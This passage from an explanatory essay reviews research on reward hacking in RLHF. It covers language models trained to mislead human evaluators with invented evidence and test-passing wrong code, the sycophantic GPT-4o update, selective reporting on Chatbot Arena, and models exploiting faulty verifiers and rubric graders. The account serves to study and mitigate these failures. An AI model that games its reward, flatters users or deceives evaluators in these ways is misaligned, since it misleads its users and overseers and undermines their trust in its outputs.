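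For the questions, the researchers trained the language model against two reward models in turn, a general one based on votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had also relied on a few simple tests. The table compares results before and after RLHF. The last column covers only cases where both versions of the language model were wrong.

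| Task | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the language model was correct. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. When the trained model defended a wrong answer, it invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

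These results need a large qualification. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the passages from about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. They estimated that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

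Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they used the newer model but left out the same information as before, accuracy stayed close to chance. They lacked the resources to repeat the other experiments and did not rerun the human study. They also found that about a third of the programming prompts had been cut short, a milder version of the same fault.

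In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team argue that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read it. The second point is reasonable, since many raters can't check what they read. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the language model, which then had no way to earn approval by being right. The human results are still evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing, but poor evidence of how often this happens when the language model has the facts and the reward model can check them.

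### The GPT-4o update

A clearer case from a deployed product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning its answers pleased users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. OpenAI said it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

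The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It notes that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

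Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the trial. None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. The trial and the new reward both relied on what users approved of at the time, so the trial was unlikely to expose a fault in the reward. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when trial results are good.

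The account is candid but contains no measurements, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the ratings.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a small bias in raters' comparisons can become a large bias in the trained model. Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer 55 per cent of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. A Bradley-Terry model would score the agreeable answer 0.2 points higher. Under the exp(r/τ) rule for ideal RLHF training, with the drift penalty τ set at 0.1, training would then raise the model's rate of agreement from 50 to 88 per cent. An equally slight preference for disagreement would shift the rate just as far the other way.

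### Chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, ranks language models by paired comparison, the method Thurstone used to rank crimes by seriousness. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and publish the scores. Developers have a reason to optimise for a high rank because it brings publicity.

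In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

This is another example of the optimizer's curse. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena, which runs the website, points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap and that such a difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise. If the margins of about 20 points are the usual 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about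 20 points too high.

The two sides disagree about how much this matters. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, although their summary gives 100 points for ten. LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a gain of 11 points raises an even chance of winning to 51.6 per cent, and a gain of 50 points raises it to 57 per cent. LMArena adds that the advantage fades as new votes arrive after release. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

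Testing versions that really differ also selects the one that Arena's visitors like best, an effect that new votes don't remove. LMArena considers this a benefit, and it is one if those visitors want the same things as a model's other users. Singh and colleagues looked for signs of narrower improvement by training a small model on different mixtures of data. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the model won 23.5 per cent of comparisons with Llama 3.1 when trained with no Arena data and 49.9 per cent when Arena data made up 70 per cent of the mixture. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent.

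The improvement did not carry over to the second test, which works as an audit, as in the school studies. But MMLU measures knowledge, which practice at answering visitors' prompts would hardly increase, so the model may still have improved in other conversations. LMArena also notes that the answers on Arena-Hard were judged by a language model rather than by Arena's visitors.

The rankings also become less reliable when the mix of prompts changes, because a model that the site has stopped showing keeps a score based on the old mix. Russian prompts, for example, grew from 1 per cent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task, and found that retiring one of them halfway through changed the ranking of the rest. They also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public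 models without announcing it. LMArena has said it will mark retired models clearly.

Presentation also affects the votes. The programmer Simon Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better. Analysts can correct for this by adding the difference in length or formatting to the Bradley-Terry model, as Arena's "style control" does:

log-odds that A beats B = a − b + w × (A's length − B's length)

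Suppose A leads B by 0.3 points, but A's answers are 200 words longer and each extra 100 words is worth 0.1 points to voters. The adjusted lead is 0.1 points. The adjustment assumes that the extra length has no value in itself. If A's answers are longer because they explain more, the adjustment removes part of a real advantage.

Similar corrections during training help only partly. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO and still found overoptimisation, possibly more than without it. Even when longer answers are no longer rewarded, training can push a model towards other features that the comparisons overvalue.

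### Penalties for drifting from the original model

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, RLHF's usual penalty for diverging from the initial model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given divergence, models trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores than models trained without it, but no higher gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

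*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) was somewhat more favourable. It tested small language models with and without the penalty. Training without a safeguard usually brought only a modest improvement. The penalty worked fairly well, and periodically replacing the original reference model with a more recent one sometimes worked better. The paper's own method, which favours solutions where small changes to the model have little effect on the reward, did best overall. Its lead was largest when the reward model was weak.

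Even a well-chosen penalty leaves the reward model's mistakes in place. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and notes that some large training runs with rule-based rewards now omit it. The penalty can also do harm. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was already making a model less likely to exploit a faulty check, but a strong penalty pulled the model back towards its original behaviour, and its accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. The penalty helps only if the original model behaves better than the one training would otherwise produce.

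### Ensembles of reward models

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* describes three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: take the average, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose four reward models give one answer scores of 3, 3, 3 and −1, and all give another answer 1.5. The first answer ranks higher by average, 2 to 1.5. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 1.5 to −1, and also when half the variance is subtracted from the average, 1.5 to 0.5.

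*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested the idea with a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles did better than single reward models, particularly when each member had separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns from general text. But some exploits worked on every member because the members all made similar errors.

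Adding more members to the ensemble would not solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, training against it converges on the result of training against the members' average reward, including any bias they share. For example, suppose each reward model has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and all of them overvalue confident wording by 0.8 points. Averaging 100 of them reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to 0.1 but leaves the 0.8-point bias unchanged. Disagreement between members is also an unreliable warning of error. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), earlier research found that disagreement was only weakly related to the members' actual errors, partly because the members came from the same language model.

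### Fresh comparisons

Gao and colleagues' formula implies a large benefit from refitting the reward model to comparisons of the new answers after each round of training. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, k rounds that each cover a distance of d/k give

gold score = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

This is k times the gain from a single round of length d/k. If each round stopped at its own peak, ten rounds would give ten times the best gain achievable in one. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

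*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated training with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and improvements began to level off after the third. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most robust approach, although it limited how far the system could improve.

These are simulations in which the judge is right by definition. Fresh comparisons would not have exposed GPT-4o's flattery if the new raters had enjoyed it as much as the users in the trial did.

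### Checkable rewards

Rewards that a program can check don't require a model of human choice. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits them with driving the recent progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

A check can still accept wrong answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* trained models to explain decisions under written policies. The researchers had turned these policies into code, so they could calculate the correct reward for every output. They then introduced faults into the check. Training against a check that was too generous led to a lower true reward than training against the exact check. The results come from fairly small models and one training method.

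*Wrong the Same Way* reports a more extreme case, in which a model's share of exploits rose from 5 to 100 per cent during training and its accuracy fell from 93 per cent to zero. When the experimenters gave each prompt its own policy, exploits stayed rarer than in the original model. A trick that works on many prompts can spread because success on one prompt makes the model more likely to use it on the others.

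When answers can't be checked exactly, a language model can grade them against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the main side effect". *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of stronger models to check the criteria that the grader credited as newly met during training. With a weak grader on medical questions, about 39 per cent of this new credit was wrong at first, and the share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend.

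A better grader therefore kept the errors from growing in these experiments, though it did not remove them. The panel, like the grader, was made up of language models, so it could miss any error they shared. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports a "reliability cliff", a sharp fall in agreement with the truth once a program can no longer check the reward.

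### Problems in current models

Sycophancy is the best-documented remaining problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* cites evidence from 2025 that it persists in frontier systems. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes research in which AI systems giving personal advice endorsed users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises a study of 17 language models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, while larger size and reasoning training made models more resistant to it.

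RLHF does not make this inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, notes that the direction of the change depends on the bias in the comparisons. There is evidence of such a bias in at least one widely used data set, Anthropic's comparisons, where researchers found that agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose.

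Excessive length is still a concern. *Rufus-Air* applies a length penalty during RLHF, and Liu and colleagues list repetitive, wordy and exaggerated answers among the usual signs that a system is exploiting its reward model. Length is easy to measure, but sycophancy is harder to detect from ratings, because users may be satisfied with advice only because they wanted to hear it. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends asking questions with known answers while varying the opinion that the user expresses, and scoring agreement separately from correctness. If the model's answer to a factual question changes with the user's opinion, at least one of its answers is wrong, even if users rate them all highly.
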